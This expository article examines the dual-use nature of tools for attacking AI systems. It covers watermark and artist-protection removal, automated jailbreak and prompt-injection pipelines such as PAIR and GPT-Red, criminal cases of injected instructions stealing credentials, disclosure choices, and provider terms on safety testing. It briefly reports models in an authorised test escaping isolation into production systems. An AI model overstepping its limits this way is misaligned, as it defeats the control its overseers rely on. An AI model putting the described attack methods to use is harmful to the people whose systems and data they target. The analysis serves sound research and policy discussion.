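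One response is to put the watermark in the content of the picture. Tree-Ring, a semantic watermark, influences what the generator draws, so the marked picture may differ greatly in its pixels from the unmarked one while showing a similar scene. The theorem covers only changes of limited size, and Tree-Ring withstood regeneration in Zhao and colleagues' tests. They do not consider it a perfect solution, because the mark becomes "somewhat 'visible'". It also must be added while the picture is being generated, so a photographer cannot apply it to a finished photo.

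Newer pixel watermarks are hard to lose by accident. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes Meta's Pixel Seal as the current state of the art and says its marks survive recompression and changes of file format. But the mark is still a limited change to pixels, so the theorem applies to it too. The same paper reports that a regeneration-based system won a watermark-removal contest at NeurIPS 2024. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes removing a mark from escaping forensic detection, since a picture without a watermark can still carry other signs of tampering.

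### Removing artists' protection

Someone who wants to copy an artist's style can fine-tune an image generator on a few of the artist's pictures. Tools such as Glaze and Mist make small changes to artwork before the artist publishes it, to disrupt this training. The altered images are adversarial examples that protect the artwork by targeting the copier's model.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. They tried four ways to bypass the protection, including forms of noise and regeneration, and trained a generator on the resulting images. People then compared its pictures with those from a generator trained on unprotected art. They would prefer the pictures made from protected art about half the time if the protection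 had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

The best method had a median score above 40% against each of the three tools, so most of the protection was gone. Contemporary artists were protected no better than historical ones, with scores of 43.5% and 42.2%. The score against Glaze was 30% even when the researchers made no attempt to remove it, because their training program differed slightly from the one in Glaze's original tests. The judges were online workers rather than artists, and might have missed flaws that an artist would see. Protection also varied widely between artists, and the tools gave them no way to check how well their own work was protected.

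Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which targets the methods in the study. Hönig and colleagues reply that this cannot protect pictures already online, since anyone may have kept a copy with the older protection. An artist must choose a protection before knowing what software a copier will use, and the copier can then try several methods and keep the best result.

A later study, *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), found a similar weakness in tools that protect pictures from AI editing. It tested six of these tools on 2,100 editing tasks. When the pictures were cleaned with a different kind of model from the one the protection targeted, a standard measure of the damage to the edits fell by 50–70%. After one successful cleaning, a user could edit the picture freely.

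### Whether the tool is an attack or a defence

The table compares the uses of the operation.

| What the operation removes | Who planted it | Who removes it | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change that fools a classifier | An attacker | The classifier's owner | Defence |
| An invisible watermark | An AI company or copyright holder | Someone hiding a picture's origin | Attack |
| A change that disrupts copying | An artist | Someone copying the style | Attack |

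Zhao and colleagues write that "purification is a defense strategy while watermark removal is an attack". As with most of the other roles that models play, the difference is what someone uses the operation for. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) applies purification in another field, to hide traces of image manipulation from investigators. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* shows that removal can be unintentional, because an ordinary user may weaken the protection just by opening a picture in an editor built on a different model. A program can still be specialised for one use, as when TARO adds a model trained on attacks against classifiers.

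The same amount of cleaning can be a weak defence against a well-informed attacker but a strong attack on an artist's protected picture, largely because of the order of events. An attacker can study the cleaning step that protects a classifier and then design a change to survive it, as Lee and Kim did. The artist cannot respond, because the cleaning happens after the picture is published, sometimes years later.

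A website that purifies all uploaded images to protect its classifier may also erase the watermarks that identify AI-generated pictures, so it should check images for watermarks before purifying them.

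## Whether these tools help attackers more than defenders

A technology is dual-use if it serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives the example of a port scanner, a program that finds the open entry points on a network, which a security team can then close or a criminal can use to get in. Attack writers, judges and diffusion purifiers are dual-use in the same way.

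So are kitchen knives, which is why the label alone doesn't settle whether anyone should restrict a tool. Restriction can mean keeping the tool private, training a model to refuse certain work, or giving access only to approved users. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. General-purpose components make attacks on AI systems cheaper or more effective.
2. Attackers gain more from these components than they could get by other means.
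3. The attackers' gain outweighs the defenders' gain from the same components.
4. Restrictions would actually bind attackers.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. For example, a restriction that attackers can easily get around burdens only the defenders. The premises can also hold for some tools and not others, so a single verdict on all the tools is unlikely to be right.

### One pipeline, two operators

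Suppose a shop has an AI assistant that can look up customers' addresses. The shop's developer sets up one model to write messages that might trick the assistant into revealing an address, and another to judge the replies. An intruder obtains the same program and runs it against the assistant. The developer and the intruder send the same hundred messages, and the same three work. Developers routinely do this kind of testing. OpenAI, for example, has described using GPT-4 Turbo to generate examples of forbidden advice, then training a separate model to trick ChatGPT into giving it.

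One difference is that the developer has permission, but this does not guarantee good conduct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a data thief who claimed that two of the companies they had broken into and extorted had paid them bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000. Permission also covers only certain systems. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) recounts an incident disclosed by OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which models in an authorised test escaped their isolated environment and broke into real production systems.

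Developers and intruders may also attack different targets. A careful developer would attack a copy of the assistant that contains only invented customer records, so a successful attack would expose no real customers. An intruder can practise on a copy, as GPT-Red did before it attacked the vending machine, but eventually has to attack the live system.

The developer and the intruder differ most in how they use the three messages that worked, since the developer uses them to fix the weaknesses and the intruder uses them to collect addresses. A stranger who tests the assistant without permission but takes no data and reports the flaws does less harm than an employee who has permission and sells the flaws.

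A company whose model writes the attacks cannot tell the developer from the intruder by their messages, because both send the same requests. Anthropic ran into this problem in biology, where research on a toxin can lead to a painkiller or a weapon. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and that providers also need information about the user's account and institution.

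Requests sometimes contain clues about the user's intent. Oathout and colleagues rate supplying a working scanner as a medium-severity failure if the user asked to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a target. But an attacker can lie about owning the target. Biasini and colleagues at Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied prompt logs left on attackers' computers and found that simply claiming to have permission was usually enough to get a model's help.

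### How much criminal use there is

There is little public evidence that criminals use such pipelines against AI systems. Criminals have attacked AI systems with the help of AI agents in a few cases, but none is known to have involved the full loop of attacker model, target and judge that researchers use.

The best-documented case is a Russian-speaking extortionist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 and who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms. This actor planted instructions in the automated system that an AI company used for evaluations. The system followed them and disclosed its credentials, including keys to several providers' AI models. The actor used the stolen keys to run further attacks at the victim's expense, and went on to attack about thirty AI companies in about four days, making small changes for each. AI agents did much of the scouting and intrusion. Anthropic does not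 say whether a model wrote the planted instructions. If one did, this would be a criminal counterpart of GPT-Red.

Another case in the same report seems closer to the researchers' method. An AI developer that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. Most failed, but the developer then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. GPTFuzzer uses the same search-and-select procedure, though it is unclear from the report what wrote the developer's requests. The attacker was also a rival company breaking Anthropic's rules, not a criminal gang.

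Other criminals want the models mainly as a resource. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that hijacks models left open to outsiders and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. Anthropic also saw several actors use prompt injection to steal keys from services that resell access to AI models. Criminals can sell the stolen keys, use them to run their own attacks, and hide behind the rightful owner's identity.

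Prompt injections also turn up on ordinary web pages. Google searched the public web for known injection patterns and found that the number of injections it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Google expects further growth because attackers have begun automating their work with AI agents. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers currently consider the attacks fairly unsophisticated, but a search for known patterns would tend to miss sophisticated ones.

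Broader counts of attacks are of limited help. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported cyberattacks since January 2023 in which the attackers used or may have used AI, 177 of them from 2026. It grades 146 as confirmed. The list covers attacks on any kind of system, not just AI systems, so it leaves most of the question here unanswered. Its compilers also warn that it includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up.

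The shortage of evidence is hard to interpret. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with any provider. Biasini's team did have attackers' own logs and found no sophisticated techniques for tricking models. However, those logs came from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, so more careful attackers may behave differently.

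### Cheaper attacks, and for whom

The evidence that components make attacks cheaper is strong. Each successful PAIR attack on Vicuna cost less than three US cents, and AutoRISE's two runs together cost $116. In the real cyber operations that Anthropic disrupted, AI had taken over scouting, tool-building and data processing that used to require a team, though Anthropic found no entirely new techniques. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 political and related organisations and got inside at least 14.

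The evidence that AI also makes attacks better is less consistent. In Biasini's logs, results depended heavily on the attacker's existing skill. Novices built working malicious tools that did little and that they could not improve, while experts built sophisticated ones. If AI mostly multiplies the skill an attacker already has, the number of dangerous attackers may grow more slowly than the falling cost suggests.

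A small academic test also had mixed results. *BioRT-Bench* (Ahamed, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to write attacks meant to get help with misusing biology. The table shows how often two well-defended models refused 40 requests.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused | GPT-5.4 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 75% | 65% |
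| PAIR | 68% | 70% |
| Crescendo, which builds up to the request over several turns | 38% | 13% |

PAIR made almost no difference, with each change amounting to two or three requests out of 40, while Crescendo made a large difference using the same model to write its messages. The researchers tested a weak version of PAIR, allowing only three rewrites per request, far fewer than the 90 queries in its original tests. The results still show that adding a capable model to an attack does not automatically improve it.

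### What attackers could get anyway

A component might make attacks much easier but add little danger if attackers already have something as good. Biasini's logs suggest that many do. Attackers who can get past a model's safeguards by claiming to have permission don't need PAIR, let alone GPT-Red. One attacker whose model wouldn't help switched to an uncensored version, which worked.

Ahamed and colleagues found the same kind of alternative in biology. They scored each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific, usable answer). On plain requests with no attack, DeepSeek V4-flash averaged 0.88 and Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.79, compared with 0.15 for Claude and 0.16 for GPT-5.4. Nobody checked the scores against human ratings, and DeepSeek's model was also the judge, but the gap is too wide for modest errors to explain. Someone who wants such an answer has little reason to spend money on jailbreaking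 Claude.

This objection is much weaker for prompt injection. Someone seeking forbidden information can use whichever model is least likely to refuse, but someone who wants a particular company's data has to break the agent that holds it, even if an uncensored model helps write the attack. Trained attacker models have also shown their clearest advantage in prompt injection, where GPT-Red kept solving hard data-theft tasks after the prompted GPT-5.5 had stopped making progress.

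A jailbreak is also more useful when the target is much more capable than the models that would not refuse the request. An attacker who needs the best available model to find a software flaw may gain nothing from a weaker model that doesn't refuse. Components are therefore most plausibly an added advantage to attackers in injections against well-defended agents and jailbreaks of the most capable models. For ordinary misuse, free alternatives are usually good enough.

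### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can start first, which is a large advantage. A developer can attack a model for months before anyone else can use it, with access to its token probabilities and internal workings. It can also bring in outside help, as when OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. After finding a weakness, a developer can retrain the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and the improvement reaches every user of the hosted service at once.

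Attackers have a different advantage in that they may need to succeed only once. If a developer fixes 95 out of 100 weaknesses, an attacker can still use one of the other five.

That advantage is real but easy to exaggerate, because finding the remaining weakness takes work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so retraining that cuts p from 20% to 1% raises the average from 5 attempts to 100. At one cent per attempt, the average cost rises from five cents to a dollar, which will deter nobody. But a hundred attempts on a live service are much easier to notice than five, and the provider can close the account. Retraining therefore protects best when the provider also monitors for repeated failures.

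Attackers also gain more from a single success in some attacks than in others. One prompt injection can be enough to empty a mailbox, but someone without training who is trying to build a weapon gains little from a single answer.

Whether a tool favours defence depends partly on whether its likely targets can be repaired. Many defenders cannot retrain anything. A shop that rents its assistant has to wait for the provider to fix the model. An open-weight developer can publish a better version, but the old one stays on people's computers. Artists cannot repair a picture that others have already copied.

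OpenAI had to weigh these advantages when it decided what to do with GPT-Red, and it kept the model in-house, separate from its products. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red*, it did this to keep the model's malicious abilities "out of the hands of adversarial actors". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reported in stronger terms that OpenAI considers the model too dangerous to give anyone else access to it.

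OpenAI has good reason to keep GPT-Red private. It can break nearly all of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. If OpenAI released it, attackers could use it immediately, while the owners of thousands of agents would need time to find and fix their weaknesses. Keeping it private preserves the defenders' head start, and copying it would be expensive given the scale of its training.

The decision prevents other defenders from using GPT-Red on their own agents. Giving vetted developers access through OpenAI's servers would be a compromise, because OpenAI could log the attacks and stop anyone who aimed them at someone else's system. If the model itself leaked, OpenAI would lose that control. Even with the head start, robustness "remains far from solved", according to the *GPT-Red* paper.

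GPT-Red therefore helps defenders more than attackers as long as OpenAI keeps it private, but a public release could reverse that. This supports restricting who may use such a model, but not banning its development, since a ban would have left GPT-5.6 easier to attack.

### Whether restrictions would bind attackers

Opponents of restriction most often cite evidence that attackers can switch to other models. In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that provides data and testing to AI developers, tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts requesting help with cyber misuse. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker ability and 20 tactics for getting a model to comply. A language model judged whether each reply was both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. In the results, which Oathout and colleagues published in November, the leading open-weight model gave such replies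 to 44% of the prompts. The rate was under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the best two.

The open-weight model produced violations on about 814 prompts, and each of the best closed models did so on fewer than 19. Oathout and colleagues conclude that a frontier model that refuses to explain a port scanner "protects no one", because the developer loses help and the attacker asks a more permissive model.

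That conclusion is sound for port scanners, which textbooks explain, but the test provides little support for it beyond such cases. The 44% was the highest rate among the six models, so it does not describe open-weight models in general. The prompts concerned ordinary cybersecurity rather than attacks on AI systems. Each was a single message, with no attacker model to revise it after a refusal, and repeated attempts would probably raise the closed models' rates. The test also measured how willing the models were to help, and a willing model may be less able. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and governments, so it benefits when results show large differences between models and a need for careful measurement.

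The usual attacker models in research have been open-weight ones, from Mixtral in PAIR to Kimi K2.5 in BioRT-Bench, which no provider can withdraw. Providers also struggle to keep determined users off hosted models. The activist who attacked political organisations ran the campaign for a month on stolen keys, mixing its traffic with that of the keys' owners. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

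Restrictions have worked better for the strongest models. GTG-50020, an actor whose stated goal was access to an unreleased version of Claude, tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Anthropic also found no cyber operations that used its Fable or Mythos models. However, Anthropic built the safeguards itself, and attackers may have found the cheaper models sufficient.

Restricting the best models mostly delays attackers. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, so a restricted ability is likely to become freely available before long. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses. Restricting something that open-weight models already do well achieves very little, and it takes help away from people who obey the rules.

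### What researchers publish

Researchers face the same question on a smaller scale whenever they develop a new attack. They can publish everything, keep everything secret or choose something in between.

| Work | Made public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| *Claudini* | Code and attacks | – |
| *GPT-Red* | Training method, results and sample attacks | The model |
| BioRT-Bench | Test framework, judge, scoring rules and categories | The 40 requests, successful conversations, working jailbreaks and full replies |

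Publishing an attack in full lets others check the results and defenders test against the real attack, but it also saves criminals work. Anthropic found that GTG-50020 and the activist both used publicly available frameworks for AI-driven hacking, such as PentAGI. This is the most direct evidence that attackers use published tools. They might have succeeded without them, since other groups in Anthropic's report built their own.

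Ahamed and colleagues released their framework because it combines methods that were already public and so gives attackers little that is new. A working jailbreak for a biological request could do harm immediately, so they kept the requests private, even though they had tried to make them harmless. A team member other than its author had to read each request and confirm that it taught the reader nothing dangerous.

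This caution makes the results harder to check. Other people can run the framework with new requests, but they cannot repeat the original experiment or see whether the judge scored the replies correctly. Independent checks matter because the project took 72 hours, no human validated the judge, and Kimi K2.5 was both an attacker and a target. Sharing the withheld material privately with a few independent reviewers would address much of the problem.

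The researchers acknowledge that their results could still guide an adversary even with the attacks withheld, since anyone can see which models answered most freely. But customers and regulators can use the same figures to find out which safeguards are weak, and a safety test published without them would have little purpose.

Secrecy also protects less when other people can make the same discovery. The *GPT-Red* paper prints examples of an attack that imitates the target's reasoning. OpenAI's model found this attack without help, and three outside researchers, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, found it at about the same time. By the time OpenAI published the paper, its newest model, GPT-5.6, already resisted the attack nearly every time, so publishing the examples put that model at little risk.

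Few outside researchers can arrange a fix before they publish an attack, but they can report it to the model's owner and wait. Waiting works for a hosted model because users lose access to the old version when the provider replaces it. An attack on an open-weight model keeps working for as long as people run that version, so waiting does not remove the reason to withhold a dangerous example.

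## What provider terms and model licences allow

A researcher who builds an attack like PAIR from hosted models may need permission from several companies. The attacker model, the judge and the target can each come from a different provider with its own terms (a contract, usage policy or licence). A test that complies with the attacker model's terms can still break the target's.

### The rules for hosted models

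The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) add rules for personal accounts, while businesses and developers who use the API accept a separate Services Agreement. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) date from May, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. Developers who build on Gemini, Google's main model, also accept the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

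| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | No circumvention of OpenAI's safeguards and no "unsolicited safety testing" | No jailbreaking or prompt injection without prior authorisation | No content that helps people get round safety filters | No specific clause |
| Automated access | Through the API, but no automated extraction from personal accounts | Through the API, but no automated creation of accounts | Through the API | None |
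| Training other models | No substitutes for OpenAI's models, with an exception for some classifiers | No training on outputs without prior authorisation | No models that compete with the Gemini services | No competing products |
| Research | Evaluation and benchmarking allowed, other exceptions case by case | Security testing allowed with the system owner's authorisation | Possible exceptions for scientific or educational work | No exception stated |

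All four companies also prohibit harmful uses, but their wording differs in ways that affect testers. OpenAI bars people from using its services "for" weapons development or illicit activities, so the user's purpose matters. Anthropic also treats instructing Claude to produce harmful outputs as bypassing its guardrails, so a tester needs authorisation even without intending to use the answer. In practice, OpenAI's separate clause on circumventing safeguards would cover many of the same tests.

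PAIR's program sends up to 90 messages per goal. Using a script to collect the replies from a personal ChatGPT account would break OpenAI's ban on extracting output automatically, so a researcher would need an API account, which is meant for automated use. Midjourney also bans automated tools but offers no such alternative, so a researcher would have to generate every image manually.

Two OpenAI customers may also face different rules on the same day. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, most policy updates do not apply to order forms that both sides signed before OpenAI announced the change, so a large customer with such an order form may keep the older policies until it renews.

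### Writing attacks on another company's model

OpenAI's policy appears to let a researcher use one of its current models, a successor to GPT-4, to write jailbreaks for another company's chatbot if the chatbot's owner has requested the test. Without that request, the ban on "unsolicited safety testing" appears to forbid it. A prompt injection that takes data from the other company's agent would also fall under the policy's ban on compromising or breaching another's system.

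The policy does not define "unsolicited safety testing". The phrase appears just before "circumventing our safeguards", so it may refer only to tests of OpenAI's own products. But the phrase itself lacks the word "our", which suggests that it covers tests of anyone's products. On that broad reading, it would cover a test of an open-weight model on the researcher's own computer, because the model's developer has not asked for the test. That would be odd, since the test affects nobody else's system and people publish such models partly so that others can study them. It is unclear whether OpenAI would object.

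The other company's consent also does not permit the researcher to jailbreak the attacker model. If the OpenAI model refuses to write the attack and the researcher tricks it into complying, the researcher has circumvented OpenAI's safeguards.

Anthropic's policy is harder to apply to authorised tests. Its section on compromising computer systems permits security research if the user owns the system, has the owner's authorisation, or is working within an authorised bug bounty programme, but only for that section. A different section bars using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services" and has no exception for research. A company that hires someone to attack its own chatbot has presumably agreed to let its guardrails be tested, so the sensible reading is that the clause does not apply. A cautious researcher would still ask Anthropic first, particularly for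 a project like AutoRISE, in which Claude Code wrote jailbreaks for models from several companies.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy restricts the use of Gemini as an attacker because it bars generating content that facilitates the circumvention of safety filters. The ban is in a section that covers other companies' services as well as Google's own. Google "may" make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Its announcement of this wording, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, also mentioned academic and journalistic uses. However, the policy doesn't commit Google to making exceptions or include a way to apply for one, so a university researcher whose account is suspended would have a good argument for an exception but couldn't have been assured of one in advance.

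The terms of the target model's provider apply regardless of which model writes the attack messages. An attack on Claude needs Anthropic's authorisation even if Mixtral generates the messages on the researcher's own machine.

### Grading harmful replies

Using a model as a judge is the easiest of the common roles to justify. OpenAI expressly allows model evaluation and benchmarking, and a judge that reads a harmful reply and returns a verdict gives no one new help in causing harm. Anthropic's policy has no clause against such grading. A judge like the one Davis and colleagues designed is a little harder to justify because it has to write out the harmful request that a reply would satisfy, though it does not answer that request.

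Whether OpenAI allows a researcher to grade answers with its models can depend on how the researcher uses the grades. OpenAI bars customers from using its models to provide labels, scores, rankings or rewards for training a model intended as an alternative to its own. The ban also covers evaluation results that are later used for training. A researcher may therefore ask an OpenAI model to grade a rival chatbot's answers and publish the success rate, but may not use those grades to train the rival without permission.

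This rule can restrict safety work. OpenAI also forbids using its models to select or filter training data for a substitute model, with no exception for removing dangerous material. The repair of Gemma that Skye and Eam described raises the same problem, because one OpenAI model wrote the training conversations and another graded the results. Gemma is a general-purpose assistant that many people could use in place of ChatGPT. Someone who repeated the experiment on their own account might therefore need OpenAI's approval, even though the aim was to restore refusals rather than to build a competitor.

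It is less clear whether OpenAI's terms allow training an attacker model using grades from OpenAI's models. A small model that only writes attacks is not much of a substitute for ChatGPT. It might substitute for GPT-Red, but OpenAI does not offer GPT-Red to customers.

### Training a guard on a model's outputs

Whether OpenAI's terms allow a guard classifier trained on its models' outputs depends largely on who receives the classifier. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement contains a "Permitted Exception" for models mainly intended to categorise, classify or organise data. Customers may build such a model from OpenAI's outputs as long as they do not distribute it or make it commercially available to third parties. The November 2026 usage policies tightened the rules on training but explicitly kept this exception.

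A hospital could therefore ask an OpenAI model for thousands of example messages, train a guard on them and use it to protect an internal chatbot. If the hospital published the guard's weights, the exception would no longer apply, and the general rule would bar the guard only if it competed with OpenAI's models or could replace them. A public guard might count as an alternative, because OpenAI provides moderation tools and has published GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open-weight guard. It is also unclear whether the exception covers a company that runs its guard inside a paid product, since customers benefit from the guard without receiving a copy.

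The condition conflicts with good research practice, because the contract most clearly permits guards that nobody outside the organisation can examine. Researchers publish their classifiers so that others can check and reuse them, and Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as a judge partly because its weights were open.

Anthropic's documents are less consistent. The Anthropic policy bars using outputs to train "an AI model" without prior authorisation, which taken literally includes a small guard. Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train models that do not compete with Anthropic's own. Its examples include content categorisation and anomaly detection, which describe a guard well. Yet the same article requires written permission to train or develop AI models and prohibits "using Outputs as training targets", which includes training a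 classifier to reproduce Claude's labels.

The commercial terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, target competing products and "competing AI models". Together, the documents suggest that Anthropic does not mean to stop customers from training ordinary classifiers, but a customer who wants certainty needs written permission.

Google's Gemini terms bar developing models that compete with services such as the Gemini API. A guard model that only passes or blocks messages is hard to describe as a competitor, but a chatbot trained on Gemini's answers plainly would be one.

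### Making adversarial pictures with a downloaded model

People who download an image model are bound by a licence rather than account terms. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence of August 2022. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, which lets anyone use, change and share a model but forbids certain uses. Stable Diffusion 2, which Sato and colleagues used for their altered stop signs, came with a close variant of that licence.

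The uses that Open RAIL-M prohibits include breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassing people and spreading verifiably false information to harm others. Anyone who shares a modified version must pass on the same restrictions. The licence does not mention adversarial examples, and it does not prohibit removing the model's safety filter or training a competitor. Making a misleading stop sign and testing it on a detector in a laboratory is therefore allowed. Putting the sign up beside a public road to confuse passing cars would be illegal regardless of the licence, and would breach the licence for that reason.

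Copying an artist's style is a harder case. Someone might use Stable Diffusion to remove the protection that Glaze adds to a picture and then train a generator on the result. If this infringes copyright, it breaches the licence's rule against unlawful use. But courts have not settled when training on copyrighted pictures is lawful, so it is unclear when the rule applies.

Later licences include more terms about revenue and competition. Stability AI's Community License, introduced in July 2024, is free for research and for businesses with annual revenue under $1 million. It forbids using the models or their outputs to create or improve a rival foundational generative model. This restriction does not cover a guard or an object detector trained on generated pictures, since neither is a generative model.

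Black Forest Labs, a company founded by researchers who had worked on Stable Diffusion, released its FLUX.1 models in August 2024 under different licences. FLUX.1 [schnell] uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. The licence for FLUX.1 [dev] allows non-commercial use, including research and testing by companies outside their live products. Users may sell the images it generates but may not use them to train a competing model. A university could use either version to test a detector, but a security firm that charged clients for such tests would probably need a commercial licence for [dev].

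Once a researcher uploads a picture meant to jailbreak a hosted assistant such as Claude or Gemini, the assistant provider's rules on safeguards also apply, even if the image model's licence doesn't address jailbreaking.

The same experiment is riskier with a hosted generator. Midjourney forbids using its service to deceive anyone or to mislead recipients about the nature of a picture. This rule probably does not cover a picture that fools only a detector in a laboratory, because no person is deceived. But Midjourney also reserves the right to ban an account for any reason.

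### Filters, suspensions and intermediaries

Providers mostly enforce their terms with software. A filter blocks a request or a reply, and the provider may then review the account. Anthropic says a block does not by itself mean the user broke the policy. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, suspend or close the account.

According to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human review to look for prompt injections, among other things. Google notifies users of confirmed violations, and repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the whole Google account. Researchers who keep email and files in their Google account therefore have a strong reason to use a separate one.

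Business customers have somewhat more protection. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to give notice before a suspension, to keep the restriction narrow when it responds to a security emergency, and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. It can act without notice where necessary. OpenAI and Google let users appeal, but Midjourney's terms describe no appeal process.

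These automated systems cause particular trouble for the use of models as judges, because a researcher who submits thousands of harmful replies for grading can look much like someone trying to misuse the model. Grading may be within the rules, but the system screens the text before anyone learns why it was sent. Schwinn and colleagues left closed models out of their audit partly because of account suspensions over grading. As a result, the audit's findings on hard cases do not directly cover the hosted judges that many papers use.

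A provider's rules still apply to developers who buy access through another company, such as OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies through a single account. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required services to obtain its review and approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. A public red-teaming site where visitors send their own messages straight to the model might need this approval, but an ordinary application that uses an OpenAI model for one of its features does not.

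According to its API documentation, OpenRouter also returns an error when a moderated model's filter flags a request, and the error message can include the reasons and part of the flagged text. Researchers can use this error to identify requests that a filter stopped. A program that counted the error as a refusal by the target model would make the model itself look safer than it is.

Anthropic allows access to Claude through cloud companies and authorised resellers, and its policy applies to their customers too. It bars services that resell Claude without permission or route requests through personal subscriptions. A researcher who uses a barred service risks losing access partway through an experiment, and may not be sure which model produced the answers.

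### Whether a court would enforce the terms

A provider can close an account on its own, but it must go to court to win damages or an injunction (an order to stop). *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that many AI terms would be hard to enforce in court under US law. When it was written, providers had suspended accounts, but no model developer had sought damages or an injunction to enforce such terms.

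A licence permits something that the owner could otherwise forbid, and for software or pictures the power to forbid it usually comes from copyright. US copyright protects work by human authors. Henderson and Lemley conclude that it largely covers neither a model's weights nor its outputs, because an automated training process produces the weights and the model produces the outputs, so there may be nothing to license.

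A provider could instead sue for breach of contract, but US federal copyright law may block the claim. It overrides some state-law claims that would create rights equivalent to copyright, possibly including claims that enforce a ban on reusing uncopyrighted outputs. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less willing to enforce clauses against competing models than clauses against harmful use. They also find that US laws against computer intrusion and against breaking digital locks offer providers limited help.

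A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a researcher publishes GPT-4's replies and a third party trains a chatbot on them, OpenAI may have a claim against the researcher but a much weaker one against the third party. OpenAI also assigns ownership of outputs to its customers, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI controls every later use.

Companies still cannot safely ignore the terms. The May 2025 agreement sends most disputes to arbitration, but it lets OpenAI ask a court to stop unauthorised use. A customer who breaks the agreement's restrictions can also become liable for indirect losses, such as lost profits, which the contract otherwise excludes. Few university laboratories would want to be the test case for Henderson and Lemley's doubts, which no court has fully examined.

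The terms therefore most affect people who have something to lose, such as an honest researcher with a named account, who can lose access to the models a project depends on. GTG-50020, the extortionist who attacked AI companies with stolen keys, had no account in good standing to lose. The terms also cannot practically be enforced against someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home. Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislators, not companies, decide which uses of AI are unlawful, partly because private terms discourage good-faith research.

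### Retired models and repeatable experiments

Provider terms also give researchers no right to keep using the model they tested. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI notifies the customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and the customer may then end the contract. If OpenAI discontinues a service, it promises personal users advance notice and a refund of prepaid fees. Midjourney asks its customers not to "create any dependencies on any attributes of the Services".

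OpenAI releases dated versions of its models, often called snapshots, so that developers can keep using the same one for a while. Its deprecation notices gave these shutdown dates for versions of GPT-4 in the API:

| Version | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with vision, preview of November 2023 | 6 December 2024 |
| GPT-4 with the longer 32,000-token limit | 6 June 2025 |
| GPT-4, original snapshot of March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
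| GPT-4 Turbo, preview of November 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, preview of January 2024 | 26 March 2026 |

PAIR succeeded for 48% of goals on the January 2024 preview. Once OpenAI withdraws a snapshot, outsiders can no longer repeat an experiment on it. They can run PAIR on a newer model, but a different result could come from the model, from changes to the filters around it, or from chance. Outsiders can still repeat the parts of the study that used the open-weight models Vicuna and Llama 2.

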